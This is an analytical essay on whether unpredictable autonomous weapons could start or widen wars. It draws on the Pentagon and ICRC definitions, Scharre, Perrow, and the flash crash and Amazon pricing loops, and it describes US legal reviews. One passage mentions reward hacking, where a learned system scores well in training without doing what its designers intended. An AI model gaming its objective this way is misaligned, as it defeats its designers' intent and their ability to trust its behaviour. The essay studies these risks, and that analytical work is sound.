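# Unpredictable Autonomous Weapons and the Risk of Unintended Conflict

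## What autonomous weapons are and how they can surprise their users

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Warships have carried such guns since around 1980 as a last defence against missiles, and some armies now have drones that circle an area until their sensors detect something that matches a stored description. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026, 128 states agreed a text on the subject, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text was not yet public at the time.

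Much of the debate over autonomous weapons concerns unpredictability. A weapon that selects its own targets might attack someone its users never meant to attack, and some analysts fear that such an attack could start or widen a war, or violate the laws of war. Others reply that states can predict a weapon's behavior well enough and have their own reasons not to field erratic ones.

### What counts as autonomous

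The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that states had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons for most of the CCW talks. Much of the discussion has instead relied on two definitions, one American and one from the Red Cross.

The American definition comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that sets US policy. It counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, the system can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." Selecting a target means identifying the particular object or group to attack, and engaging it means attacking it. The definition includes supervised autonomous weapons, which an operator watches and can override, because these too will attack if the operator does nothing. The directive does not cover mines, although a mine also goes off without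 anyone choosing the victim.

The *International Committee of the Red Cross position on autonomous weapon systems* (2021) defines these weapons as ones that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention." Sensors collect information from the surroundings, software compares it with a generalised "target profile" (such as the signal of a certain kind of radar, or the shape and heat of a tank), and a match sets off the strike. Peter Maurer, then the committee's president, said in a speech that Defense One (2021) reported that "they fire themselves when triggered by their environment, not by the user."

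According to the ICRC, the user does not choose or even know the specific target, or the precise time or place of the attack. The American text does not say this directly but implies it, since if the weapon selects the target, the person who activated it did not, and cannot name the target beforehand. The Defense Department requires the weapon to complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or seek more input from the operator. Suppose an officer sends a weapon along sixty kilometres of coast for two hours to attack any air-defence radar it detects. The officer knows the kind of target, the strip of coast and the two hours, but not which radar the weapon will hit, when it will hit it, or whether it will hit anything.

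### A gun, a loitering munition and a guided drone

The Phalanx, a radar-directed gun on warships, is the clearest example. Its radar tracks objects approaching the ship, its computer picks out those whose speed and course match an incoming missile's, and the gun fires at them. Sailors turn it on and can turn it off, but in automatic mode nobody approves each burst, because a missile flying just above the waves leaves only seconds to respond. The Phalanx fits both definitions, although US officials have at times not counted existing systems as autonomous weapons.

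A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that waits over an area and then dives onto a target. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, searches for enemy radars by their emissions and destroys them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 commentary, calls it arguably autonomous under the American definition. The Harpy's user knows much less about what the weapon will do than the user of a Phalanx, which is bolted to a ship and shoots at things flying towards it.

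With automatic terminal guidance, a person picks the target and the machine only guides the weapon through the last part of its flight. The operator of an early Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, flew it for most of its journey and gave up control at the final dive, which the onboard guidance could complete even if the radio link failed. The Defense Department calls this a semi-autonomous weapon because an operator selected the target. Having a person choose the target makes surprises less likely, but they can still happen. The department also counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximise the probability that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. Even when crews follow those procedures, something else may be in view, and the missile could strike it instead.

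The line between the categories is less clear than the definitions suggest. Under the directive, an operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is hard to say whether the operator or the drones selected them. The same hardware can also fall into either category. Anduril, an American arms maker, sells a drone called the Altius that can find and track targets by itself, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack.

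Observers also disagree about how far full autonomy has reached the battlefield, and any count of such weapons depends on the definition used. Just Security, relying on Ukrainian intelligence and other reports, treats the V2U, a drone that Russia used in Ukraine from February 2025, as an autonomous weapon already in use. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. A few pages later, they describe Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems.

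Bondar and Mande's larger complaint about the American definition is that people apply it only to the drone itself. They want it to also cover software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets to hundreds of drones and sets the time of attack, because once such software runs without an operator, it would select and engage targets in the directive's sense. The definition may yet cover it, since a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that.

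### Where the surprises come from

Malfunctions are only some of the ways an autonomous weapon can go wrong, though the word is usually used for all of them. A radar-hunting munition like the Harpy is a good test case because its task is so simple. The incidents below are invented.

An autonomous weapon can attack the wrong target even when every part works, if the fault is in its specification, the statement of what it should do. Officials might require a munition to attack every radar of a certain model, not knowing that a neutral neighbour has bought the same model. The programmers implement the requirement correctly, and the munition hits the neutral country's radar. With a coding error, the specification is sound but the program departs from it. For instance, a programmer might truncate the coordinates of the search area to one decimal place of a degree, which can move the boundary by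 up to eleven kilometres, enough in some places to cross a border. A hardware fault, such as a damaged antenna that gives a bearing ten degrees out, can cause the same stray attack even if the code is flawless.

A weapon can also encounter situations that nobody designed for. For example, a storm might wreck the radar at a civilian airport, and the air force might lend the airport a mobile military radar to guide airliners down. The weapon's designers had assumed that military radars are used for military purposes. This could also be called a bad specification, and the line is blurry, but it depends roughly on whether a careful designer could have foreseen the problem at the time.

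Machine learning adds a source of error that is harder to inspect. The munition might also carry a camera and a classifier that confirms the target. Engineers train the classifier on thousands of labelled pictures, from which it extracts statistical regularities, instead of writing its rules by hand. If all the pictures of radar vehicles were taken in summer, the classifier may do very well in summer but label a lorry with a folded crane as "radar" in the first snow. An inspector would find no faulty line of code to explain the mistake. *AI in the Military Domain* (2025), published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), warns that the quality, availability and biases of data may lead to unpredictable and harmful outcomes across military uses of AI.

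Two machines can also surprise their users even when each works properly. Suppose the defender has a chain of transmitters, each of which switches off automatically when a munition approaches, while the next one switches on. The munition turns towards each new signal, and the attack moves step by step to the far end of the search area, where neither side expected any fighting. The engineers on each side could test their own system for years without seeing this, because it happens only when the two systems interact.

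An enemy may also cause surprises deliberately. A cheap decoy on the roof of a block of flats can imitate a radar, and false satellite-navigation signals (spoofing) can shift the munition's estimate of its own position. Snow interferes with the classifier by chance, but an enemy looks for its weak points, so it is unsafe to assume that the inputs in battle will resemble a fair sample of any set of conditions.

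Finally, the weapon may do what its makers intended while its operator expects something else. Suppose a "hold" command stops the munition from starting new searches but does not cancel an attack already under way. An operator who believes the command stops everything will be surprised when the munition continues its attack. Time pressure makes this worse. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) identifies short decision times as a condition that raises the risk of failure when people work with autonomous systems. The paper covers high-stakes AI in general, not only weapons, but a weapon under attack also leaves very little time for decisions.

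The Defense Department's definition of "failure" covers most of this. Its listed causes include human error, malfunctions, coding errors, jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Learned behaviour and interaction between machines are not listed, but the list is explicitly open-ended, and the directive elsewhere calls for testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". Among the invented incidents above, only the coding error and the damaged antenna are malfunctions in the strict sense of hardware or software that does not work as designed. Even a weapon guaranteed free of malfunctions could therefore attack something its users did not want attacked.

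### Reliability and predictability

Reliability is how often a system does what its makers designed it to do under stated conditions. Predictability is how well its builders or users can tell in advance what it will do in a given situation. In a simple weapon the two tend to go together, but a system can have either one without the other.

A weapon's failure rate does not show what its failures will be like. Suppose a hypothetical artillery shell fails to explode 5 percent of the time. A gunner knows what this failure looks like and allows for it. In a thousand shots there will be about fifty duds, which will land roughly where the gunner aimed. A hypothetical autonomous munition that goes wrong once in ten thousand flights is far more reliable by any ordinary measure, but nobody can describe its failure beforehand. It might dive into open water or attack a neutral warship.

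A failure rate is also an average over the conditions of the test. If testers measured it in a desert in clear weather, they still don't know how often the weapon would fail in a crowded strait.

In *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), UNIDIR researcher Arthur Holland Michel pairs predictability with understandability. AI should do what people expect of it, and for reasons they can understand. Understandability matters because an operator who has watched a system perform a thousand times may predict the next run quite well without knowing why the system behaves as it does, but can't tell when the pattern is about to break. Someone who knows that the classifier relies on the outline of an antenna can at least guess that snow on the antenna will matter. Holland Michel also argues that the proper level of predictability should be decided for each use. This makes sense because a gun that fires only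 at fast objects over open sea needs less predictability than a munition that searches a city.

His next report dealt with failures that come from data. In its summary, UNIDIR (2021) called them "known unknowns": autonomous systems will not always perform in the field as they did in testing, and they are liable to failures that are inevitable but impossible to anticipate. When UNIDIR released the report, Holland Michel went further, saying that all complex weapons fail but that autonomous ones are unique because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable." "Unique" is probably too strong, since power stations and airliners have also failed in ways that their engineers did not foresee. On his account, people can foresee that failures will happen but not which ones, so a commander can still plan for them by using the weapon only in a small area and for a short time. Even so,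 users cannot tell from a weapon's good record what a failure will look like.

CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, makes this separation in its study of the operational risk of autonomous weapons. It assumes that the weapon performs its basic functions, within the laws of war, under most operating conditions. CNAS admits that the assumption is contestable, but uses it to set ordinary unreliability aside and focus on what happens in the remaining conditions.

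### Escalation and the two bodies of law

An unintended engagement occurs when a weapon attacks a person or object that its users did not mean to attack. A conflict escalates when it grows in violence or extent. An unintended engagement alone is not escalation, which usually takes a response from the other side.

Accidental escalation occurs when a conflict grows through an act that nobody in authority intended. The munition that dives onto the neutral neighbour's radar would cause accidental escalation if the neighbour shot back. Inadvertent escalation begins with a deliberate act whose effect on the other side nobody foresaw. For example, a commander orders an attack on a radar to clear a path for aircraft, unaware that the radar also gives warning of nuclear attack. The weapon does what the commander ordered, but the enemy's leaders conclude that a nuclear strike is on its way. Autonomous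 weapons make some cases hard to classify, because a commander may intend the launch but not the particular attack that follows. Under these definitions, such a case is accidental because nobody in authority intended the attack. The government that was attacked sees only where the munition came from and has to guess whether anyone intended the attack.

The legal questions fall under two bodies of law. The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law or *jus in bello*, govern how the parties to a conflict may fight. Attackers must distinguish soldiers and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, must not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and must take precautions to spare civilians. These rules bind both sides equally, whoever started the fighting. The law on the resort to force, or *jus ad bellum*, governs whether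 a state may use force against another. The UN Charter forbids such force except in self-defence or with the authority of the Security Council.

An attack can comply with the law on the resort to force but violate the laws of war, or the reverse. A state that destroys its neighbour's military radar in peacetime, unprovoked and with no civilians nearby, violates the law on the resort to force even though the target is military. A state that is lawfully defending itself still violates the laws of war if it deliberately bombs a clinic full of civilians.

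The ICRC (2026) lists "the danger of conflict escalation" beside challenges to compliance with the laws of war, and both worries recur throughout the debate. The first is unintended conflict, in which a weapon's unforeseen attack draws states into a war, or a larger war, that none of them chose. The second is unlawful conduct, because people who cannot say in advance who or what a weapon will strike cannot make the judgements about civilians that the laws of war require. A stray attack on a country at peace would also raise questions under the law on the resort to force.

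## The case that a malfunctioning weapon could start or widen a war

Four things have to happen in sequence for an unintended engagement to grow into a war. First, a weapon attacks someone its users did not mean to attack. Second, the same weapon, or others like it, repeats the mistake before anyone stops it. Third, the attacked country's government concludes that someone ordered the attack. Fourth, that government responds with force. The sequence could begin with a malfunction or with a bad specification in a weapon that works as built.

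### An armed boat in disputed waters

Suppose a navy keeps ten uncrewed patrol boats, each with a machine gun, around a shoal that a neighbouring country also claims. The neighbour often jams radio links in the area, so the navy lets the boats defend themselves without human approval. Their software classes a small craft as an attacker if it comes within a kilometre at thirty knots or more and does not respond to a recorded warning. A launch from the neighbour's coastguard speeds towards one of the boats because an officer wants to photograph it. The launch's crew cannot hear the warning over their engines. At thirty knots, the launch would cover the last kilometre in about 65 seconds, but the patrol boat opens fire well before then.

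A mistaken attack could happen if a state sent a weapon that may fire without approval into a tense area, and the weapon's software misclassified a harmless act as hostile. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, considered such a deployment plausible in a crisis, even by states that would avoid it in peacetime. An uncrewed craft that can fire without approval puts no crew at risk, reacts quickly and can defend itself if an enemy cuts its communications. A loitering munition like the Harpy cannot return from a patrol, so launching one is already a decision to use force. A craft that returns to base can patrol before any fighting has begun, and its users may then have left the decision to start fighting to the machine.

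Two more launches hurry over to pick up survivors. They are also small, fast and heading straight for the autonomous boat, which fires on them too. Other coastguard crews race to help, passing more boats that run the same software. A mistake repeats like this if the conditions that caused it recur before the owner can stop the machines. Here the first attack recreates those conditions by drawing rescuers who approach at speed. To stop the boats, the owner has to notice the shooting, work out what is going wrong and get a command through the jamming.

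Suppose a fault causes a country's autonomous armed boats to fire on five of a neighbour's vessels, in three places, within twenty minutes. The neighbour's ministers might believe that one shooting was a mistake, but five would look planned. They would treat the attack as deliberate if they found that more believable than a fault and the boats' owner could not persuade them otherwise. The owner may not yet know what happened, and a government that had planned the attack would also call it an accident. Scharre makes the same point about the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington. The Soviets would have learned little from an American denial, since the Americans would have denied a real attack too.

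States could do some of this persuading in advance. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which was meant to manage encounters between their navies. The new agreement would give states a forum for sharing information about the military systems they deploy that use machine learning. Ministers who already knew that the boats fire at anything small, fast and close would have more reason to believe that a fault caused the shooting.

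Finally, the neighbour needs the means to hit back and a reason not to wait. It might sink only the boats, which would kill nobody and could leave room for talks. If it expects more attacks, it might instead strike the base that runs the boats, killing sailors. If the two countries were already at war, the same sequence could widen the fighting, for example if the boats fired on a third country's navy.

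A mistaken attack leads to fighting only if it is repeated, read as hostile and met with an armed reply. If each of these steps had a one in ten chance of following the last, only one mistaken attack in a thousand would end in fighting. But the later steps are probably more likely than that in the situations that matter. Repeated attacks look more like they were ordered, and the tension that led the navy to deploy the boats also leads the neighbour to expect an attack and answer it quickly. No machine has to decide on war for any of this to happen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) traces such escalation to a mixture of automated systems, human decisions, incomplete information and pressure to respond.

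### One mistake, many machines

Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who wrote the study for CNAS, accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control, but he focuses on how much harm it does when it fails. He defines a system's "damage potential" as the harm it could do, if it failed, before an operator could correct it. This depends on the weapon's power, range, ammunition supply and speed of attack, the kind of target, and how long the correction takes.

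He compares four radar-hunting weapons that share one flaw, a seeker that misidentifies friendly or civilian objects as enemy radars. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target its crew has already chosen, so it could hit the wrong object only if one were in its narrow field of view during that time. The Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to find a wrong target, but it can hit only one. The other two weapons are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles and return to base. One needs a controller's approval before each shot, so the controller can refuse the next shot as soon as something looks wrong. The other needs no approval and could keep attacking until it runs out of missiles.

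The difference between human and machine error grows when a military owns many weapons running the same program, because they may all make the same mistake. Human errors vary from person to person, and Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of people would make "precisely the same mistake in precisely the same way."

Suppose a hundred patrol boats each meet the same ambiguous approach, and each has a 1 percent chance of misreading it and firing. If a human gunner on each boat judges independently, the navy should expect one mistaken attack on average. Five or more would happen only about once in 300 such trials, and a hundred practically never. If all the boats run the same software and the approach looks the same to each, either all of them fire or none do. The average is still one mistaken attack, but there is now a 1 percent chance of a hundred.

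Real cases probably lie between these extremes. Gunners who took the same course may share the same bad habit, and no two boats operate in exactly the same waves and light. A navy could also run different programs on different boats, though it would then have more programs to test.

Scharre proposes that a person approve each attack wherever communications allow. That person may approve a mistaken attack but can still refuse the next. In 2003, for example, crews of American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and then halted the system. With the C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells over bases, software marks the airspace around friendly aircraft as a no-fire zone, and an operator must still press a button before the gun engages a target. Scharre compares relying on an operator who can only override the weapon to handing the steering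 wheel to an inattentive passenger at motorway speed. Override alone gives less protection than approval because the weapon keeps firing until the operator understands the problem.

Jamming can remove the remedy entirely, so designers have to decide beforehand what a weapon may do when it loses contact. Under a "fail-safe" rule, it attacks only targets that people approved earlier. A "fail-dangerous" rule also allows limited force in self-defence, and a "fail-deadly" rule further allows the weapon to attack new targets it finds. Scharre thinks that "fail-dangerous" might be justified. However, the boats at the shoal follow that rule, and it does not protect the coastguard, because the boats may use force against anything that meets their software's definition of an attack.

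### Normal accidents

Scharre accepts that complex autonomous systems may behave predictably under most conditions, but argues that nobody can check every condition. Here he draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, author of *Normal Accidents* (1984).

Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in the long run when a system is both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in.

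The textbook example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but a valve left closed blocked their water, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. The reactor shut down automatically, but its core was still hot and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let out steam, as it should, but then stuck open without the operators knowing. All this took thirteen seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one. Nobody died, but the cleanup cost $1 billion. Each fault was ordinary and preventable, but nobody had foreseen the combination, and both valves were part of the plant's safety equipment.

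The patrol boats are complex in this sense, because their behaviour depends on a radar, a speed threshold, a loudspeaker, the jamming and the habits of a foreign coastguard. They are also tightly coupled, because the first shot follows less than a minute after the launch comes within a kilometre. In Perrow's terms, having a person approve each shot loosens the coupling. Software that learns from data may add surprises. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, point to "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well in training without doing what its designers wanted.

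Accidents become likely over time partly because small daily risks add up. If each of the ten boats has a one in 10,000 chance per day of a mistaken attack, the chance of at least one in four years is about 77 percent. Under Perrow's theory, nobody can be sure of the one in 10,000 figure, because it leaves out the combinations that nobody has thought of. Scharre cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about one in 100, among engineers, to one in 100,000, among managers. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, fewer than 100 missions after Challenger.

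A weakness of the theory is that its claim that accidents are "inevitable in the long run" is almost impossible to refute, since its defenders can always say that a safe system has not run for long enough. The claim also gives no timescale, and a navy needs to know whether to expect an accident in five years or in five hundred.

Other scholars hold that well-run organisations can operate hazardous systems with very few accidents. Scharre also describes this view, drawing on *Managing the Unexpected* by Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe. Such "high-reliability organisations" train their people well, watch for possible failures and keep learning from near misses. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. After the last of these, the Thresher, it set up SUBSAFE, a programme of checks on design, materials, construction and testing. Over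 the next forty years, it lost only one more submarine, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified.

Scharre doubts that this success would carry over to autonomous weapons. American submariners are an unusual community, and Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. Even people who handle nuclear weapons get careless. In 2007 an American bomber crew unknowingly flew six nuclear weapons from North Dakota to Louisiana.

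The submarine record is still good evidence that care can make accidents much rarer. Software has an advantage, because once engineers understand a flaw they can correct it on every boat. But everyone who works on a submarine's safety is trying to prevent accidents, whereas an enemy will look for ways to make an autonomous weapon fail. A careful navy can also check only its own boats, and what happens at the shoal may also depend on the neighbour's machines.

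### When both sides automate

Suppose the neighbour also sends uncrewed boats to the shoal. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer examine such a meeting between swarms, groups of machines that coordinate their own movements. Both want a ban on autonomous weapons.

One argument is that in a severe crisis, opposing swarms might wait close together, and the software on each side would have a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack. A swarm that waited might be destroyed before it could fire, which gives its designers a reason to let it counter-attack at once. A glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden turn or a simple malfunction could then set off an exchange. Neither side could test beforehand how the two swarms would interact, because it would need the other side's software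 as well as its own. During the Cold War, by contrast, even a ballistic missile took ten to thirty minutes to arrive, which gave officers some time to check a false alarm.

States might accept this danger because slower machines lose to faster ones. Altmann and Sauer quote Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who promised in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, except for things that happen faster than humans can react, such as electronic warfare. But Work added that the country might face "a competitor who is more willing to delegate authority to machines" and would then have to decide how to compete.

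Scharre warns of a "flash war", in which conflict between automated systems quickly escapes human control. He discussed the idea again in an interview with 80,000 Hours. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also warns that feedback loops between weapons could escalate violence before people can intervene.

Altmann and Sauer also argue that such weapons could turn a limited conflict into a nuclear one. Swarms could attack the command posts and sensors of nuclear forces, and autonomous underwater craft could track missile submarines. Even if an attacker had little confidence of success, the possibility would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous. Swarms also give an advantage to whoever attacks first, because they are cheap and hard to defend against, and they put no soldiers at risk. A government that knows this has less reason to wait for an explanation after a stray attack.

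Altmann and Sauer limit their claim about runaway escalation to opponents who both have autonomous weapons. They are right that nobody can work out every possible outcome in advance, but that does not make escalation likely. If two navies programmed their boats to back away when in doubt, the interaction between the fleets would also be untested, but the boats would probably just move apart. The outcome depends on the rules each side writes. In 2017 there were no battles between autonomous swarms to study, so Altmann and Sauer turned to markets, where opposing programs had already interacted.

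### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by nearly 10 percent, much of it within minutes. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes two US regulators' account of it. At 2.32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program tried to keep its sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

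High-speed trading firms and others bought the contracts at first. Such firms make money by reselling quickly, and they avoid holding much. On the days that Kirilenko and colleagues studied, the combined net holdings of all such intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts. Their reselling raised the trading volume, which made the program sell faster under the 9 percent rule. By 2.45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and offers to buy had fallen to less than 1 percent of their level at the start of the day.

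At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices then steadied, and by 3:08 they had almost recovered. In the meantime, other programs and ordinary investors' standing orders produced over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels.

No program had to malfunction for the crash to happen. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the most active high-speed traders kept to their usual trading pattern while prices fell. The causes remain in dispute, and in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with using trading algorithms to manipulate the market. According to Scharre, the analyses agree that automated trading made the crash worse. The crash therefore supports the claim that ordinary programs can do damage together at high speed. It is weaker evidence that they do so without an outside trigger, because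 this one began with an exceptionally large sale and may have involved deliberate manipulation.

### The $23.7 million book

In April 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon produced a simpler feedback loop. The biologist Michael Eisen wanted *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at about $35, but the two new copies cost more than $1.7 million each. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes how he watched the prices rise and worked out the rule behind them.

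Once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the rival's, so as to be slightly cheaper. A few hours later, the rival's program set its own price at 1.270589 times that figure. Eisen guessed that the dearer seller did not own the book and planned to buy the other copy if an order came in. A full round therefore multiplied the dearer price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684,

and after *n* rounds it was 1.2684ⁿ times its starting value. On the second day Eisen saw a price of $3,536,675.57. Eight rounds from there, with the unrounded factor, come to within a hundred dollars of the peak of $23,698,655.93, which the book reached on 18 April. At this rate the price doubled about every three days and would have needed only 52 days to get there from $100. The next day someone had evidently noticed, because the cheaper copy cost $106.23 and the dearer one soon followed.

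CNAS's *When ‘Killer Robots’ Declare War* (2015) uses this episode to warn that autonomous weapons could unexpectedly lead to war. A loop of this kind runs away when the two sides' factors multiply to more than one. If the higher-priced seller had asked for 1.001 times the other price, the product would have been slightly less than one, and both prices would have slowly fallen. As a crude model of fighting, suppose each navy's boats answer an attack with 10 percent more force than they received. Every full round multiplies the force by 1.21, and after ten rounds it is almost seven times as great. If one navy's boats instead answer with 20 percent less force than they received, the factor is 0.88 and the fighting dies down, even though the other navy still answers with 10 percent more. So one side can sometimes stop the spiral by itself, if it is restrained enough and can bear the losses.

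The book-pricing case also shows that speed is only part of the danger. The programs changed their prices just once a day, but the loop continued for more than a week because nobody was watching and neither program had an upper limit. Once Eisen knew both programs' rules, he could forecast the next price to five digits. Rival navies are much less likely to learn each other's rules in time, but each could limit how much its own boats may do before a person has to renew their permission.

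### Where markets and armed forces differ

The contract that led the flash crash traded on only one exchange, so a single safeguard could stop every buyer and seller at once. After the crash, the SEC, which regulates American stock markets, worked with the exchanges on limits to how far a share's price could move before trading paused. These limits interrupt sudden falls but do not prevent them. Scharre reports that they halted trading more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015.

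No shared authority can impose a pause on two hostile navies. Scharre, like Altmann and Sauer, regards this as the great difference between markets and war. Each navy can order its own boats at the shoal to stop but not the other's, and if it stops first it may lose its boats. A pause that would benefit both sides might therefore never come unless they had agreed on one beforehand and trusted each other to keep to it.

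Markets can also undo some of the harm, but nobody can undo gunfire. After the crash, regulators planned clearer rules for cancelling erroneous trades, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun*. Falling prices also tend to correct themselves, because buyers return once shares are cheap enough. But deaths usually make it harder for a government to let the matter drop.

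In other respects, war is slower than trading. A program can sell contracts for as long as someone will buy them, but a patrol boat runs out of ammunition, and people have to load more. The machines at the shoal might destroy one another in a few minutes, before either government decided anything. A war would then require people to order further attacks, and they might have hours or days to find out what had happened. They would have much less time if the first exchange had damaged something vital, such as the radars that warn of a nuclear attack.

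## The case that unpredictable weapons will not be fielded

The shootings at the shoal could happen only if a navy had built the boats, approved them and sent them out with permission to fire. One reply to the fear of accidental war is that a competent navy would never do all three. Its engineers would find the fault, its senior officials would keep the boats out of service, and its officers would not want them anyway.

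Michael W. Meier presented much of this case for the United States. After almost 23 years as an Army lawyer, he joined the State Department and headed the American delegation to the CCW's expert meetings on autonomous weapons, according to the Lieber Institute's *Michael W. Meier*. From 2016 to 2023 he advised the Army's most senior lawyer and reviewed proposed weapons, according to Just Security's *Michael W. Meier*.

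Meier gave the government's position in his statements to the CCW. He explained the American process at more length at a 2016 round table in Sanremo, Italy. The proceedings appear in the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *Weapons and international rule of law* (2022). He also wrote an article on weapons reviews for the *Temple International & Comparative Law Journal* (2016) and a chapter on strategic implications for a handbook listed in International Law Reporter's *Ohlin* (2017).

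The case appears to rest on three premises: people can foresee what a weapon will do in the uses they plan for it, reviews expose dangerous behaviour before the weapon enters service, and commanders do not want weapons they cannot control. If all three are true, a state is unlikely to field a weapon that is liable to start a conflict.

The conclusion that unpredictable weapons will not be fielded goes further than Meier did in Geneva, and he did not lay out the case this way. Meier (2015), in *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*, said that a robust policy process "can help mitigate risk" when a state develops new weapons. He said the Pentagon had extra requirements for autonomous weapons, which aimed to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. He added that these rules neither encouraged nor prohibited such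 weapons. Meier (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, still treated as an open question whether supporters of a ban or technology optimists would prove right.

So the government was describing a filter. Predicting from this that unpredictable weapons will not be fielded requires assuming that the filter catches nearly every dangerous weapon and that nobody bypasses it.

### What a state has to foresee

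Meier said at Sanremo that reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use and need not imagine every way someone might misuse it. The commander on the spot has to apply the law of targeting. Meier also thought the reviewers' task would be "significantly harder" for an autonomous weapon meant for a city than for one meant for an empty desert.

This makes the premise about foresight easier to defend, because a state can make a weapon more predictable by giving it less to do. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) argues that autonomous weapons, such as the close-in guns on warships, can be highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviours. What people know about a weapon then depends on how they develop and test it, and on where they let it operate. If the navy kept its armed boats inside its own fenced harbour, where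 nobody has a legitimate reason to travel at thirty knots, it could predict their behaviour fairly well. It can't do this at the shoal, because the boats' behaviour there also depends on what a foreign coastguard does.

Richard Moyes, of the London campaign group Article 36, drew the same distinction at Sanremo. He said reliability is partly a matter of technology, but predictability also depends on the space in which a weapon operates and how long it operates there. He expected future weapons to cover wider areas for longer periods.

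Others doubt that good design can solve the problem. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents* warns that autonomous weapons may behave in unpredictable ways that are difficult to prevent, and suggests that teaming them with people would not be enough. According to IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, machine learning can make a system more accurate at particular tasks but its overall performance less predictable. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* raises the same concern as Altmann and Sauer about how two adversaries' systems would interact.

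Someone at Sanremo asked Meier how reviewers could assess what they cannot predict. He called this a valid concern and a struggle. Testers fire a rifle a certain number of times, but he wondered whether an autonomous weapon would need 10,000 tests or 10 million, and said that engineers were working on it. Under the Pentagon's rules, though, the weapon "has to be reliable and predictable", and somebody would have to settle those questions before the lawyers could review it.

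This answer makes predictability a condition of approval. The argument is now stronger because it no longer assumes that every autonomous weapon is predictable, only that reviewers can identify the unpredictable ones and will stop them. It still fails if a weapon seems predictable to everyone who tests it but turns out not to be, so it depends heavily on how much testing can reveal.

### The three legal questions

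The United States has reviewed the legality of its weapons since 1974. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty whose Article 36 requires such reviews, but Meier considered the American ones consistent with it. A lawyer from the armed service that wants the weapon asks three questions:

1. Does the intended use aim to cause unnecessary suffering?
2. Can the users control the weapon in a way that discriminates between civilian and military targets?
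3. Does a specific treaty or other rule of law prohibit it?

The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* shows that the same questions still apply. The lawyer can also approve a weapon with conditions. The U.S. Delegation (2015) told the CCW that a review may identify restrictions on a weapon's use, or a need for special training or rules of engagement.

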